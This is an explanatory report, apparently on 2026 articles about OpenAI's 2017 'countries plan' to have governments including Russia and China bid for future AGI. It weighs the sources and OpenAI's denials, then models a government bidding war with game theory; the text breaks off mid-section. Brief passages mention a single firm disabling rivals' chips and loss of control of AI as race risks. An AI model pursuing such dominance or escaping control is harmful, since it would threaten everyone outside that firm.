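# Reports that OpenAI considered selling AI to Russia and China before Dario Amodei left

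## What was reported in September 2026, and where do the reports come from?

On 29 September 2026 the American magazine The Atlantic published an article by the technology journalist Kevin Roose about how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost the people who became its closest rivals. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with six colleagues in December 2020, and they later founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Roose traced the quarrel to 2017, when, he reported, two of OpenAI's leaders devised a plan to raise money by having governments, including Russia's and China's, compete for rights to an AI that OpenAI had not yet built. People at the company called this the "countries plan". Roose also reported that in 2020 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted to let the rapper Kanye West try the language model GPT-3 before its general release, and that a colleague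 stopped him.

Those two episodes spread most widely. By the next evening IBTimes UK had published *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), whose full headline ends with the words "Before Dario Amodei's Exit". That order is correct, but Amodei left three years after the countries plan. In those years he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was promoted, and OpenAI had shelved the plan once Microsoft's money came in. A reader who stops at the headline will probably think he left because OpenAI was about to do business with the Kremlin. 龙玥 (Long Yue) writes in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a detailed Chinese retelling of Roose's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that perhaps none of the later incidents, including the West offer, would be enough on its own to make a person resign.

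### The lab and the people in it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Nothing of the kind existed in 2017, which gives the countries plan its odd character: the governments would have been bidding on a promise. (OpenAI now speaks of AGI in the present tense. It released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the announcement that the "AGI era" had begun, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).)

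OpenAI had about 60 employees in 2017 and depended mainly on money from Elon Musk, who was on his way out. Training larger AI models takes a lot of computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and the nonprofit had no obvious way to pay for it once he left. OpenAI eventually settled on creating a for-profit arm. In 2019 it became what it called a "capped profit" company, which limits investors' returns, and took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

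Much of what outsiders know about the years OpenAI's leaders worked together comes from Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2026. Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and worked on AI at Google before he joined OpenAI. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal memo, the "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is basically a function of scale, so a bigger model will be smarter. That idea led the lab towards large language models. His sister Daniela, who came from the payments company Stripe, managed engineers and recruiting at OpenAI and for a while led the language project jointly with the researcher Alec Radford. Greg Brockman, a programmer who had also worked at Stripe, brought her in. He co-founded OpenAI and is now its president. His relations with Dario Amodei went bad early and stayed bad. Ilya Sutskever, another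 co-founder, was chief scientist and has since left. Altman took over the leadership when Musk departed. Jack Clark, the policy director, blocked the offer to West and was among the seven who left in 2020.

The order of events matters a good deal for what follows:

- **2015:** OpenAI launches as a nonprofit. Brockman tries to recruit Dario Amodei for the founding team and fails.
- **Mid-2016:** Amodei leaves Google and joins after all.
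- **Autumn 2017:** Brockman and others discuss getting governments to fund the lab in return for AGI. In December Amodei objects by email.
- **Early 2018:** Musk leaves, and Altman steps into the gap.
- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, in *Better language models and their implications*.
- **2019:** Microsoft agrees to invest a billion dollars. In November Altman tells the board that Amodei will be vice president of research.
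- **2020:** OpenAI opens GPT-3 to chosen outside users. Altman proposes West as one of them.
- **December 2020:** Amodei and six colleagues announce at an all-staff video meeting that they are leaving.
- **2021:** They formally establish Anthropic.

### How the story came out

The Atlantic article came out of a book Roose had spent years on. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* gives the book's title as *The AGI Chronicles*. Roose interviewed more than 150 people. He also obtained previously unpublished internal emails and chat messages, according to another Chinese retelling, 量子位's (QbitAI's) *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). Two days after the article appeared, he discussed the book with a reporter for CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*.

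The figure of 150 covers every subject in the book, so it is the wrong one to quote in support of the Russia and China story. For the countries plan, Roose had five people who knew about it and an email that Amodei sent in December 2017, which is good sourcing by the standards of company journalism.

Summarized and translated versions of the article also require some care, and they are a poor source for a person's exact words when an argument depends on them. Long Yue has Daniela Amodei describing Anthropic's growth as a disaster brought on by success, while QbitAI attributes the same remark to Clark. It doesn't matter here who said it, but one of the two retellings has the wrong speaker.

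Hagey had reported the substance of the countries plan six months before September. She drew on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and with people close to their leaders, according to the full text of her article, which the Greek outlet To Vima carried. In her account, the idea grew out of a presentation that an ethics adviser gave to OpenAI's leadership in the autumn of 2017. Brockman saw in it a way to raise funds, and when Amodei asked which governments he had in mind, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling to Russia and China came close to treason and considered quitting. Hagey covered this in four short paragraphs, and her article does not use the name "countries plan" or mention West. Most of it is about who got credit, who reported to whom and who could not bear to work with whom, and those details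 were its main addition to what was known. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* fairly concludes that there is plenty of evidence for the official story, in which Anthropic's founders left over safety, but that there were also personal slights, power struggles and a lasting sense of being overlooked.

In April, The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It used the insiders' name for the plan, and two people spoke about the plan under their own names. They were Clark and Page Hedley, the ethics adviser whose presentation had prompted the idea. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* repeats some of Hedley's sharper recollections. OpenAI replied that no such plan was ever taken seriously, but Farrow and Marantz, who had read documents from the time, held that it was real,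 as PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* recounts. They also had a large set of Amodei's private papers. The newsletter *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself* puts these at more than 200 pages and dates the article to 6 April. The papers also cover other matters, and Tech Brew drew on the coverage of Amodei's notes to describe a dispute over the terms of Microsoft's investment.

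The following week the law professor Kate Klonick interviewed the two reporters for a podcast. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covers the plan under national security, alongside Altman's dealings in the Gulf. So by mid-April lawyers and security specialists already had access to roughly the same story that surprised newspaper readers in the autumn.

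Roose's main additions to the reporting on the countries plan were the email, which includes Amodei's objections, and the attribution of the idea to Sutskever as well as Brockman. An OpenAI spokesperson also gave him a new statement, saying that the company had briefly considered turning itself into an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Roose also reported the offer to West and gave a detailed account of the negotiations in which the seven arranged their departure.

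The three publications are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. In a company of 60 people, perhaps a dozen would have heard such a proposal directly, and Hagey, Farrow, Marantz and Roose were all looking for them. Some of Roose's five sources had very likely talked to the other reporters. If one of them misremembers the episode, or has gradually changed the story by retelling it, the same mistake could appear in all three publications. The documents add independent evidence because their text doesn't change with retelling.

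### Who has something to gain

Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and at the time of the New Yorker article he was its head of policy. Dario Amodei, who wrote the email and kept the private papers, is its chief executive. Hedley worked at OpenAI because Amodei had hired him. Hagey and Roose protected most of their sources, so readers cannot tell how many others have ties to Anthropic, but the people with the clearest memory of objecting to the plan are naturally the ones who later left with the chief objector. (The two sides also promised, as part of the separation, not to disparage each other in public. That may be one reason so much of this story comes from people without names.)

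The witnesses' companies compete for the same customers, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) credits their rivalry with hastening the generative AI boom. The hostility is also personal. Hagey reports that Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and has compared it and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. She writes that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative". A story that OpenAI once considered selling AI to Vladimir Putin fits that strategy well. Some people at OpenAI told Roose that the Amodeis want power too and present that desire as virtue. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of both companies, according to testimony by Sutskever that Drew reported for The Information.

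The Atlantic article may also have helped Anthropic sell its shares, because it made the company's founder look principled and his competitor reckless. Hagey wrote in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the general public. On the day the article appeared, Wallstreetcn also ran a piece on the most intriguing details in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible buyers of its shares. WNYC reported that by 20 November the offering had taken place and Anthropic was one of the largest companies in the world. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic arranged the article's timing, and the release of Roose's book is enough to explain it.

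OpenAI's denials deserve the same suspicion. Its leaders also want to sell shares, and they have reason to describe an embarrassing idea from 2017 as a passing thought about international cooperation. The journalists have milder interests. Roose has a book to sell, and Hagey is Altman's biographer. But both printed unflattering details about Amodei that they would have left out if they were simply passing on Anthropic's version. Hagey reports that he lost his temper because Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. Roose quotes a former colleague who said Amodei used "because of safety" as a shortcut to winning any argument.

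The witnesses may still be right. People who leave a company over its conduct often join a competitor, and if that disqualified them, there would be almost nobody left to ask. Clark's job is a reason to look for other evidence for what he says, and there is some on the countries plan. The best is the email Amodei wrote three years before Anthropic was founded, when he had no rival firm to promote. He sent it to Brockman and Sutskever, who would have known if he was attacking a plan they had never proposed. His private notes also date from the time, but they are weaker evidence because he began keeping a record of the occasions when he believed Altman had misled him, and he chose what to include. The memories people gave to reporters in the last few years are weaker still, because by then the quarrel had hardened and a great deal of money depended on who looks trustworthy.

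The email shows that by December 2017 there was a proposal definite enough for a senior employee to argue against in writing. It can't show how far Brockman and Sutskever would have taken it, and Amodei was describing a plan he opposed.

The most reliable points are those that people on both sides accept, because they don't depend on either side's interests. OpenAI told The New Yorker that ideas about frameworks for cooperation between nations "were batted around at a high level". Hagey, whose sources include people on both sides, also wrote that the idea was only briefly batted around. So OpenAI's leaders did briefly discuss bringing governments into the building of AGI in 2017. The two sides disagree about what the governments would have received for their money.

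## What was the "countries plan", and did OpenAI mean to sell to Russia and China?

The countries plan began as a way to solve a funding problem. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders worked out that they would need billions of dollars, just as their main donor was losing patience with them. Their emails from those months help explain how a research lab of 60 people came to think of nuclear powers as customers.

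### The money OpenAI didn't have

In November 2015, as the founders prepared to launch the lab, Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Their exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. The actual sums were smaller. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

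By the following summer, that sum looked far too small. OpenAI (2024) published part of the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with a timeline that dates the change to early 2017. Its researchers were training an AI to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and found that they needed far more computing power, or compute, than they had imagined. In June, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the lab needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two for its projects to be possible "even in theory".

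In July Sutskever estimated that going from 600 chips to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus five or six million in running costs over the next year. A rich donor could pay that without much trouble. But spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially every year, and he thought AGI would eventually take "less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is more than 500 times what he was asking for that year and ten times what Musk had wanted to announce in 2015. Google's main AI group already had about 100,000 chips, by Sutskever's estimate. He told Musk that funding was the biggest thing outside the lab's direct control.

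He was in a hurry because he thought AGI was close. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much compute that, with the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which puts AGI somewhere between 2023 and 2025. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which is some reason to doubt his timelines. The countries plan makes little sense without this forecast. People who expected AGI in six to eight years could imagine that governments would soon want it very badly, whereas no government would bid for a machine that was 50 years away.

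OpenAI's leaders tried several other ideas first. In July Brockman was discussing a merger with Cerebras, a chip startup, and reported that Musk now doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right form. Brockman and Sutskever doubted it too. That summer they agreed with Musk to set up a for-profit company, but then disagreed over who would own it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with full control and a majority of the shares. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and the lab, reported that he would hardly negotiate on a stake of 50 to 60 percent. Musk registered a company for the purpose on 15 September. The others turned him down because they thought giving one man control of OpenAI's technology went against its mission.

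In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, and in February he resigned as co-chair. Also in January, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article, Altman gathered philosophers and billionaires at a Los Angeles hotel and pitched a cryptocurrency that holders could redeem "for the attention of the AGI", meaning time on OpenAI's servers. Amodei asked in his notes whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens.

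The countries plan falls between the quarrel over shares and the cryptocurrency, and it looks less strange next to them because all three schemes would have sold a claim on a machine that didn't exist. Shareholders would have received part of its profits, and token holders would have received a turn using it. People still dispute what the governments would have received.

Altman had also already sought money from the US government. From 2017 he repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. When they asked for evidence, he answered that he had heard things. One official looked into it, found no such project and concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. Altman told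 The New Yorker that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way. So OpenAI had already used one great power as a reason for another to pay when the countries plan came up, and the new element was asking both to pay.

### From coalition to bidding war

Hedley, the ethics adviser and a former public-interest lawyer, spoke to the leadership about how to avoid a catastrophic arms race in AI. Farrow and Marantz write that he suggested OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. In Hagey's slightly different account, OpenAI, as a nonprofit, would first coordinate the AI companies, which would then work with the US government, and an international arrangement would grow out of that.

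People at OpenAI were thinking about nuclear weapons from the beginning. Marantz discussed the article with the podcast host Jon Favreau in April (transcript in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had hired someone to work out how to make AGI benefit humanity, and that the model for this work was the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

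A coalition of that kind would not raise ten billion dollars. Hedley remembers that whatever he said, Brockman came back to how OpenAI could raise more money and how it could win. Brockman then made a counterproposal that the company profit from, in the New Yorker wording that PC Gamer quotes, "playing world powers—including China and Russia—against one another", for example by starting a bidding war. Hedley understood the thinking to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons, so why not for AI?

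Clark described the mechanism more exactly. Brockman's goal, he told The New Yorker, was to set up a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting alone whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if they had held back. Suppose that the United States, Russia and China are deciding whether to pay. If the other two pay, a government that refuses may soon face rivals with AGI and have none itself. If the other two refuse, the government that pays gets a large advantage. Paying looks better in both cases, so all three pay, although each of them might have preferred that nobody did. OpenAI collects three times. Clark's comment was that the arrangement "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". (Whether it would also have sped up an arms race is a separate question, and a harder one.)

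In Hagey's account, Brockman also wanted to avoid destabilising the world order, so he named the nuclear powers on the Security Council as possible buyers. These are the five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so his list was longer than the headlines suggest. Marantz heard of a similar version, in which every country would get an equivalent arsenal so that nobody dared to attack. He added drily that people who study nuclear deterrence would find some flaws in the analogy.

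This argument doesn't fit well with a bidding war. An auction raises the most money when some bidders can lose, but deterrence requires everyone to get roughly the same thing. Brockman may not have thought it through, or the proposal may have changed between meetings and the witnesses remember different versions, either of which would be normal for a brainstorm.

Roose, writing in The Atlantic, gives Brockman and Sutskever's reasoning, which the earlier articles mostly lack. According to Long Yue's summary, they expected AGI to matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it out of private hands. They reasoned that if OpenAI was going to lose the technology anyway, it might as well sell early and use the money to build it.

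An email unrelated to Amodei gives some support for this. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman replied that he agreed completely, and outlined three steps for the lab. It would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018. The third step was "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI released the email to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit, not to make a point about selling to governments, which makes it better evidence of what Brockman expected governments to do.

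But Brockman wrote "project" in the singular, and he was answering a warning about China, so he is unlikely to have meant a Chinese one. Only the United States could nationalise a company in San Francisco, though Russia and China might steal from it. Expecting the state to seize AGI is therefore a reason to make an early deal with the US government, but not to let Russia bid. Inviting other powers to bid requires a further reason, either to keep a balance between them or to get a higher price. Hagey's sources remember Brockman giving the first reason, and Hedley and Clark remember him giving the second.

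### The objections and the end of the plan

In his email of December 2017, Amodei argued that the plan would intensify an arms race it was supposed to lessen, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to QbitAI, he also argued that political systems differ so much that OpenAI might lose control over how the buyers used AGI. He questioned how OpenAI could still show that it was working for all of humanity if it traded rights to its future technology for money.

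That last point would hold even if every bidder were a friendly democracy. OpenAI's founding documents made benefiting humanity a legal duty. An auction gives the technology to whoever pays most, and there is no reason to expect the highest bidder to share it with everyone else. Much of the later coverage is about Putin, but Amodei was also objecting to the idea of a sale, whoever the buyer was.

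Brockman's idea got as far as a company meeting, where a junior researcher remembers thinking that it was "completely fucking insane". Someone who heard the pitch told Roose that it sounded like technology people selling a crazy startup, with an odd plan that ended with the government paying. Several employees talked about quitting, and Hedley believes this is why the plan was dropped. In his view, Altman always worried more about losing staff than about possibly causing a war between great powers. Hedley is guessing at Altman's motives, though he was close enough to see what happened.

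The discussion probably lasted between a few weeks and three months, since Hagey puts Hedley's presentation in the autumn and Amodei was still arguing against the plan in December. Farrow and Marantz write that OpenAI abandoned the plan in the same month that executives discussed it with a potential donor, but Landymore's summary of their article says "months later".

That donor is the only outsider OpenAI is reported to have approached about the plan. (Marantz, speaking from memory on the podcast, said "at least one investor".) No one reports a meeting with Russian or Chinese officials, a letter to them or a price, or claims that OpenAI drew up terms. IBTimes UK's headline referred to "Deals With China and Russia" but left out the United States, which its own picture caption lists first among the three countries. Readers could easily infer from the headline that there were negotiations,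 but the discussions took place among people who worked in the same office.

Brevity also distorted the earlier coverage. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, a summary of Hagey's article, labels the whole episode "The Russia/China proposal". Brockman's list, as Hagey gave it, starts with the United States and includes two of its closest allies. Russia and China were also on the list, and they are the reason people were appalled. But if OpenAI considered asking five governments for money, two of them hostile, its intention was rather different from considering a sale to Russia and China.

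### What OpenAI denies

OpenAI did not deny in either of its two statements that it had talked about governments. A representative told The New Yorker about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations", compared the idea to an International Space Station for AI, and said that to call it anything more was "utterly ridiculous". Brockman maintained that he had never seriously entertained auctioning AI models to governments. OpenAI later told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

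These statements are carefully worded. Brockman's "seriously" leaves room for a conversation that he didn't take seriously. The statement to The Atlantic rules out selling AGI, which didn't exist in 2017. In Long Yue's account, the governments would have bid for rights to future AGI technology, and in QbitAI's, for priority in using it. A lawyer could call the second of these an access agreement and truthfully deny that it was a sale. The spokesperson may simply have meant that the story is false, but the denial would be stronger if the spokesperson had said that OpenAI never discussed letting governments compete to pay for access.

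The countries behind the International Space Station each contribute to it and get a share of its use in return. The partners include Russia but not China. If the Space Station comparison is taken literally, even the cooperative version that OpenAI describes could involve governments, possibly including Russia's, paying for a share of AGI. Unlike in an auction, the partners would agree on their shares together, and no country would pay mainly out of fear that another would get AGI first.

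Amodei's email suggests that he was responding to the auction plan rather than the consortium. His warning about human rights would apply to both, because an authoritarian government could misuse either a share in a consortium or something it had won at auction. But his warning about an arms race fits a plan to make money from countries' rivalry much better than a plan for them to build one machine together, which people usually propose in order to prevent a race. Amodei may have exaggerated what Brockman was suggesting, though he was writing to Brockman himself.

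Marantz told Favreau that basically everyone in the room agrees some version of the plan came up, but they recall it differently. In his account, a cooperative idea gradually turned into a fundraising pitch and then into the question of selling to governments. QbitAI's retelling of Roose follows the same order. It says the leaders first imagined an international consortium that would develop AGI together, share the gains and manage the risks, and later considered having the United States, China, Russia and others pay to compete for early use. On this reading, most of the disagreement arises because OpenAI is describing the first weeks of the discussion, while its critics are describing the last weeks.

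This explains how two honest people could remember the same autumn so differently, especially if one of them liked the idea and stopped listening to the details. It doesn't fully reconcile the accounts, because OpenAI denies that the last stage happened at all.

### Where the accounts conflict

An older version of the story came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired and who was not part of the group that founded Anthropic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan by OpenAI's leadership to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reported the interview and asked OpenAI about the allegation. Aschenbrenner was repeating what others had told him, so he is not a new witness. He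 also had a grievance, and he placed the events several years in the past. His account is still useful because it shows that the auction story was circulating among people who knew OpenAI before Hagey, Farrow, Marantz or Roose published it.

| Account | Who devised the plan | What the governments would have received | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Sibai, reporting Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's leadership | AGI, through a bidding war | No explanation |
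| Hagey | Brockman | AGI, for the Security Council's nuclear powers | No explanation, but the discussion was brief |
| Farrow and Marantz | Brockman | The object of a bidding war between world powers | OpenAI dropped it after employees talked about quitting |
| Roose, in the retellings by Long Yue and QbitAI | Brockman and Sutskever | Rights to future AGI, or priority in using it | OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft came in |
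| OpenAI's statements | Nobody by name | A part in an international project | OpenAI considered it only briefly |

Brockman's part is the best supported, since every account that names anyone names him. Only Roose's sources support Sutskever's involvement. Farrow and Marantz interviewed Sutskever for their article and read documents from the time, and they still credit the counterproposal to Brockman. Amodei addressed his email to both men, but that doesn't settle whether Sutskever was involved, because they ran the lab day to day and Amodei would have written to both anyway.

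The other evidence of Sutskever's views that autumn is mixed. In September he had written to Musk and Altman, for himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Someone who fears that one person or country will control AGI could easily support sharing it among several powers, but would have more trouble with selling it to the highest bidder. Roose's five sources may have remembered Sutskever as a supporter of the consortium and counted him as an author of everything that followed.

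Altman's part is smaller than most retellings suggest. None of the accounts says that he thought of the plan. Landymore calls Brockman "Altman's second-in-command", but that describes their positions now. In 2017 Altman was still running the startup investor Y Combinator and visited OpenAI about once a week. Hedley's remark about staff losses implies that Altman had a say in dropping the plan, and so presumably in letting it run until then. It is fair to criticize him for letting it run, but that is different from wanting to sell AGI to Putin.

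The two explanations for the plan's end conflict because they are more than a year apart. Farrow and Marantz place its collapse before Altman's cryptocurrency weekend in January 2018, but Microsoft was negotiating its billion-dollar investment in the spring of 2019. If Microsoft's money ended the plan, the plan must have stayed open throughout 2018, and nobody reports any work on it that year. The threat of resignations fits the dates much better. Microsoft's money may instead have removed the need for funding that could have revived the idea. OpenAI still had that need in December 2018, when Musk warned that it had to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it".

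### How much weight each version can bear

Court papers from Musk's lawsuit might have been the most neutral evidence. They include many of OpenAI's early emails and passages from Brockman's diary. The diary passages that Farrow and Marantz quote are about money. In one, Brockman worries that OpenAI can't say it is committed to being a nonprofit if it becomes a company three months later. In another, he asks himself what he really wants, and his answers include what would "take me to $1B". These passages make it easier to believe Hedley's memory that Brockman kept returning to fundraising, but neither they nor the July email with its "Government project" mentions auctioning AGI to governments. The case for the countries plan depends on the interviews, Amodei's email and the documents that Farrow and Marantz read.

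That evidence makes the competitive version very probable. Hedley, Clark and Roose's sources all describe it, and Amodei's December 2017 complaint about an arms race makes little sense without it. Brockman denies their account, and OpenAI used the word "ridiculous" in a statement but provided no documents. It could have published its records of these meetings, as it published its emails with Musk when those helped its case.

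Russia and China were almost certainly among the governments that people had in mind. Hagey, Farrow and Marantz, and Roose all report this. It also follows from the plan's logic, because a bidding war among only America's allies would not have frightened any government into paying.

Whether OpenAI meant to sell to Russia and China depends on how strictly "meant" is defined. Brockman apparently liked the idea enough to raise it at a company meeting, and executives mentioned it to someone with money. Both steps went beyond thinking aloud, even though a company meeting then involved only 60 people. To make such a sale, OpenAI would next have had to ask lawyers whether American law allowed it and find someone in Moscow or Beijing to talk to, and no account describes it doing either. The evidence supports a proposal that some of its leaders pursued internally for a few weeks or months, until opposition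 from their own employees led them to drop it.

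## Would a bidding war between governments have made AI more dangerous?

Clark objected that the countries plan would put governments in a prisoner's dilemma, making it dangerous to refuse to pay OpenAI. He could be right even if the plan didn't make AI itself more dangerous. Taking money from frightened governments harms them, but it raises the risk of a war or an accident only if the payments also change what somebody builds or how carefully they build it.

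### Why both governments would pay

Suppose OpenAI offers two states rights to its future AGI at a price of 2 each. With no deal, each state's situation is worth 3. A state that holds the rights alone gains 3 from its lead, while its rival loses 3 by falling behind. If both hold the rights, neither has a lead. The table shows the results after subtracting any price paid, with State A's figure first.

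| | State B refuses | State B pays |
|---|---|---|
| State A refuses | 3, 3 (OpenAI earns 0) | 0, 4 (OpenAI earns 2) |
| State A pays | 4, 0 (OpenAI earns 2) | 1, 1 (OpenAI earns 4) |

A does better by paying, whether B refuses (4 against 3) or pays (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both pay and each ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both refused. OpenAI earns the most when both pay, even though the payments only return the two states to the balance they started with. It could raise the price to almost 3 and both states would still prefer to pay.

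But the two states lose a combined 4 and OpenAI gains 4, so the only effect is a transfer of money. With these numbers, the plan is an ugly way to raise funds but not yet an arms race. It would become one only if the payments had a side effect. They might bring AGI sooner, with less time to make it safe, or a government might hear that its rival is buying and start a crash programme of its own.

The table also rests on the assumption that nobody gets ahead if both states refuse. That was doubtful in 2017 because Google had, by Sutskever's estimate, many times more chips than OpenAI. Refusals from both governments would not have prevented AGI from being built.

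### Getting paid not to sell

Economists had studied this kind of sale two decades earlier. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia had any use for these old weapons, but both worried that Ukraine might sell weapons or fissile material to somebody else. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and both countries paid it to do so. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million for dismantling the weapons and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia apparently cancelled around $900 million of Ukraine's debt.

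An externality is a gain or loss that a deal causes to someone outside it. Ordinary auction theory leaves externalities out, so a losing bidder is unaffected by who wins. In Jehiel and colleagues' model, each buyer values owning the object and also suffers a loss if someone else gets it, and the size of the loss depends on who that is. A buyer can refuse to take part in the sale, but it can't "escape to the moon" to avoid the consequences.

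Suppose each of two states values owning AGI at 5 and loses 12 if its rival owns it. In an ordinary auction, neither would bid more than 5. Here each will pay up to 17, because the alternative to gaining 5 is losing 12. The winner pays the seller 17, and the other state pays nothing but still loses 12.

A seller can get more by threatening both states. It tells each one that it will sell to nobody if the state pays 12, and that the rival will get AGI if the state refuses. Each state would lose 12 if its rival got AGI, so each pays 12 (or a penny less), and the seller collects 24 without selling anything. Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other procedure earns more when everyone knows what each outcome is worth to each buyer. The seller should withhold the object whenever any sale would harm the other buyers by more than the winner gains, and here a sale would harm the loser by 12 and benefit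 the winner by 5. Each state ends up 12 worse off than if there had been no seller, whether or not a sale takes place, so the 7 of value that a sale destroys comes entirely out of the seller's revenue.

According to Futurism, Hedley told The New Yorker that nobody at OpenAI disputed the premise that AGI was "potentially the most destructive technology ever invented". If that premise was right, the losses were large compared with the value of owning AGI, and a purely greedy OpenAI should have taken payment from every government and sold to none, which would have kept AGI away from Putin.

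It is also fragile. When buyers don't reveal how much they value the purchase or how much harm they would cause, the seller has to go by the average harm a buyer does. Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller may then sell to an unusually dangerous buyer even though the sale does more harm than good.

### What a lab of 60 people could threaten

A seller can collect 24 only by making a threat that both states believe. Moscow might well have believed that a lab in San Francisco would sell to Washington, but Washington had much less reason to fear a delivery to Moscow, because it could forbid one.

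The model also leaves out the possibility that a buyer takes the object by force. In Long Yue's account, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to sell early because they expected governments to do this. But that risk also gave buyers good reason to offer very little, since a government won't pay 17 for something it can confiscate, and Russia won't pay much for something the United States can confiscate before delivery.

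Jehiel and colleagues assume that the object is harmless while the seller keeps it, which is reasonable for missiles due to be scrapped. But to Russia, AGI in San Francisco would look a lot like American AGI. Suppose Russia loses 10, instead of nothing, if OpenAI keeps AGI. Russia will then pay only 2 to prevent a sale to the United States. The Americans will still pay 12 to prevent a sale to Russia, so OpenAI makes 14 by withholding AGI. An outright sale still brings in 17, so this one change is enough to make selling more profitable than withholding.

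The model allows for only one object and one buyer, which suits a missile better than software, because software is easy to copy. A state that paid for exclusive rights would have to trust OpenAI not to sell a second copy, and a state that paid OpenAI to sell to nobody would get little protection if Google built AGI the following year.

Most importantly, OpenAI had no AGI to sell. If a government gave it a 1 in 100 chance of ever building AGI, the government's feared loss would fall from 12 to 0.12, and the seller's earnings from withholding would fall from 24 to 0.24. Governments may also doubt that coming second would be so terrible. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that a state would start a war over a rival's AGI only if it were "almost absolutely certain" that the AGI would finish it. Otherwise, it might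 prefer to wait and catch up. Horowitz was discussing attacks on a rival's project, but the same doubt would lower a bid. If the feared loss is 3 instead of 12, withholding earns 6 and selling earns 8, so the seller again sells.

(Some people in the industry do imagine a total loss. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in autumn 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, one of which has a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on.)

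OpenAI would therefore probably have raised very little money from governments. The pitch was the greater danger, because to attract bids OpenAI would have had to persuade governments that AGI was close, that it would settle the balance of power, and that their rivals were being offered it too. A government that believed all of this could still have declined to pay and spent the money on its own laboratory or its spies. American intelligence officials had found no evidence for Altman's claims about a Chinese AGI project, but they could have confirmed a real offer to Beijing.

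### When countries can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models what governments might do once they believe in AGI. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system or someone using it to make weapons of mass destruction.

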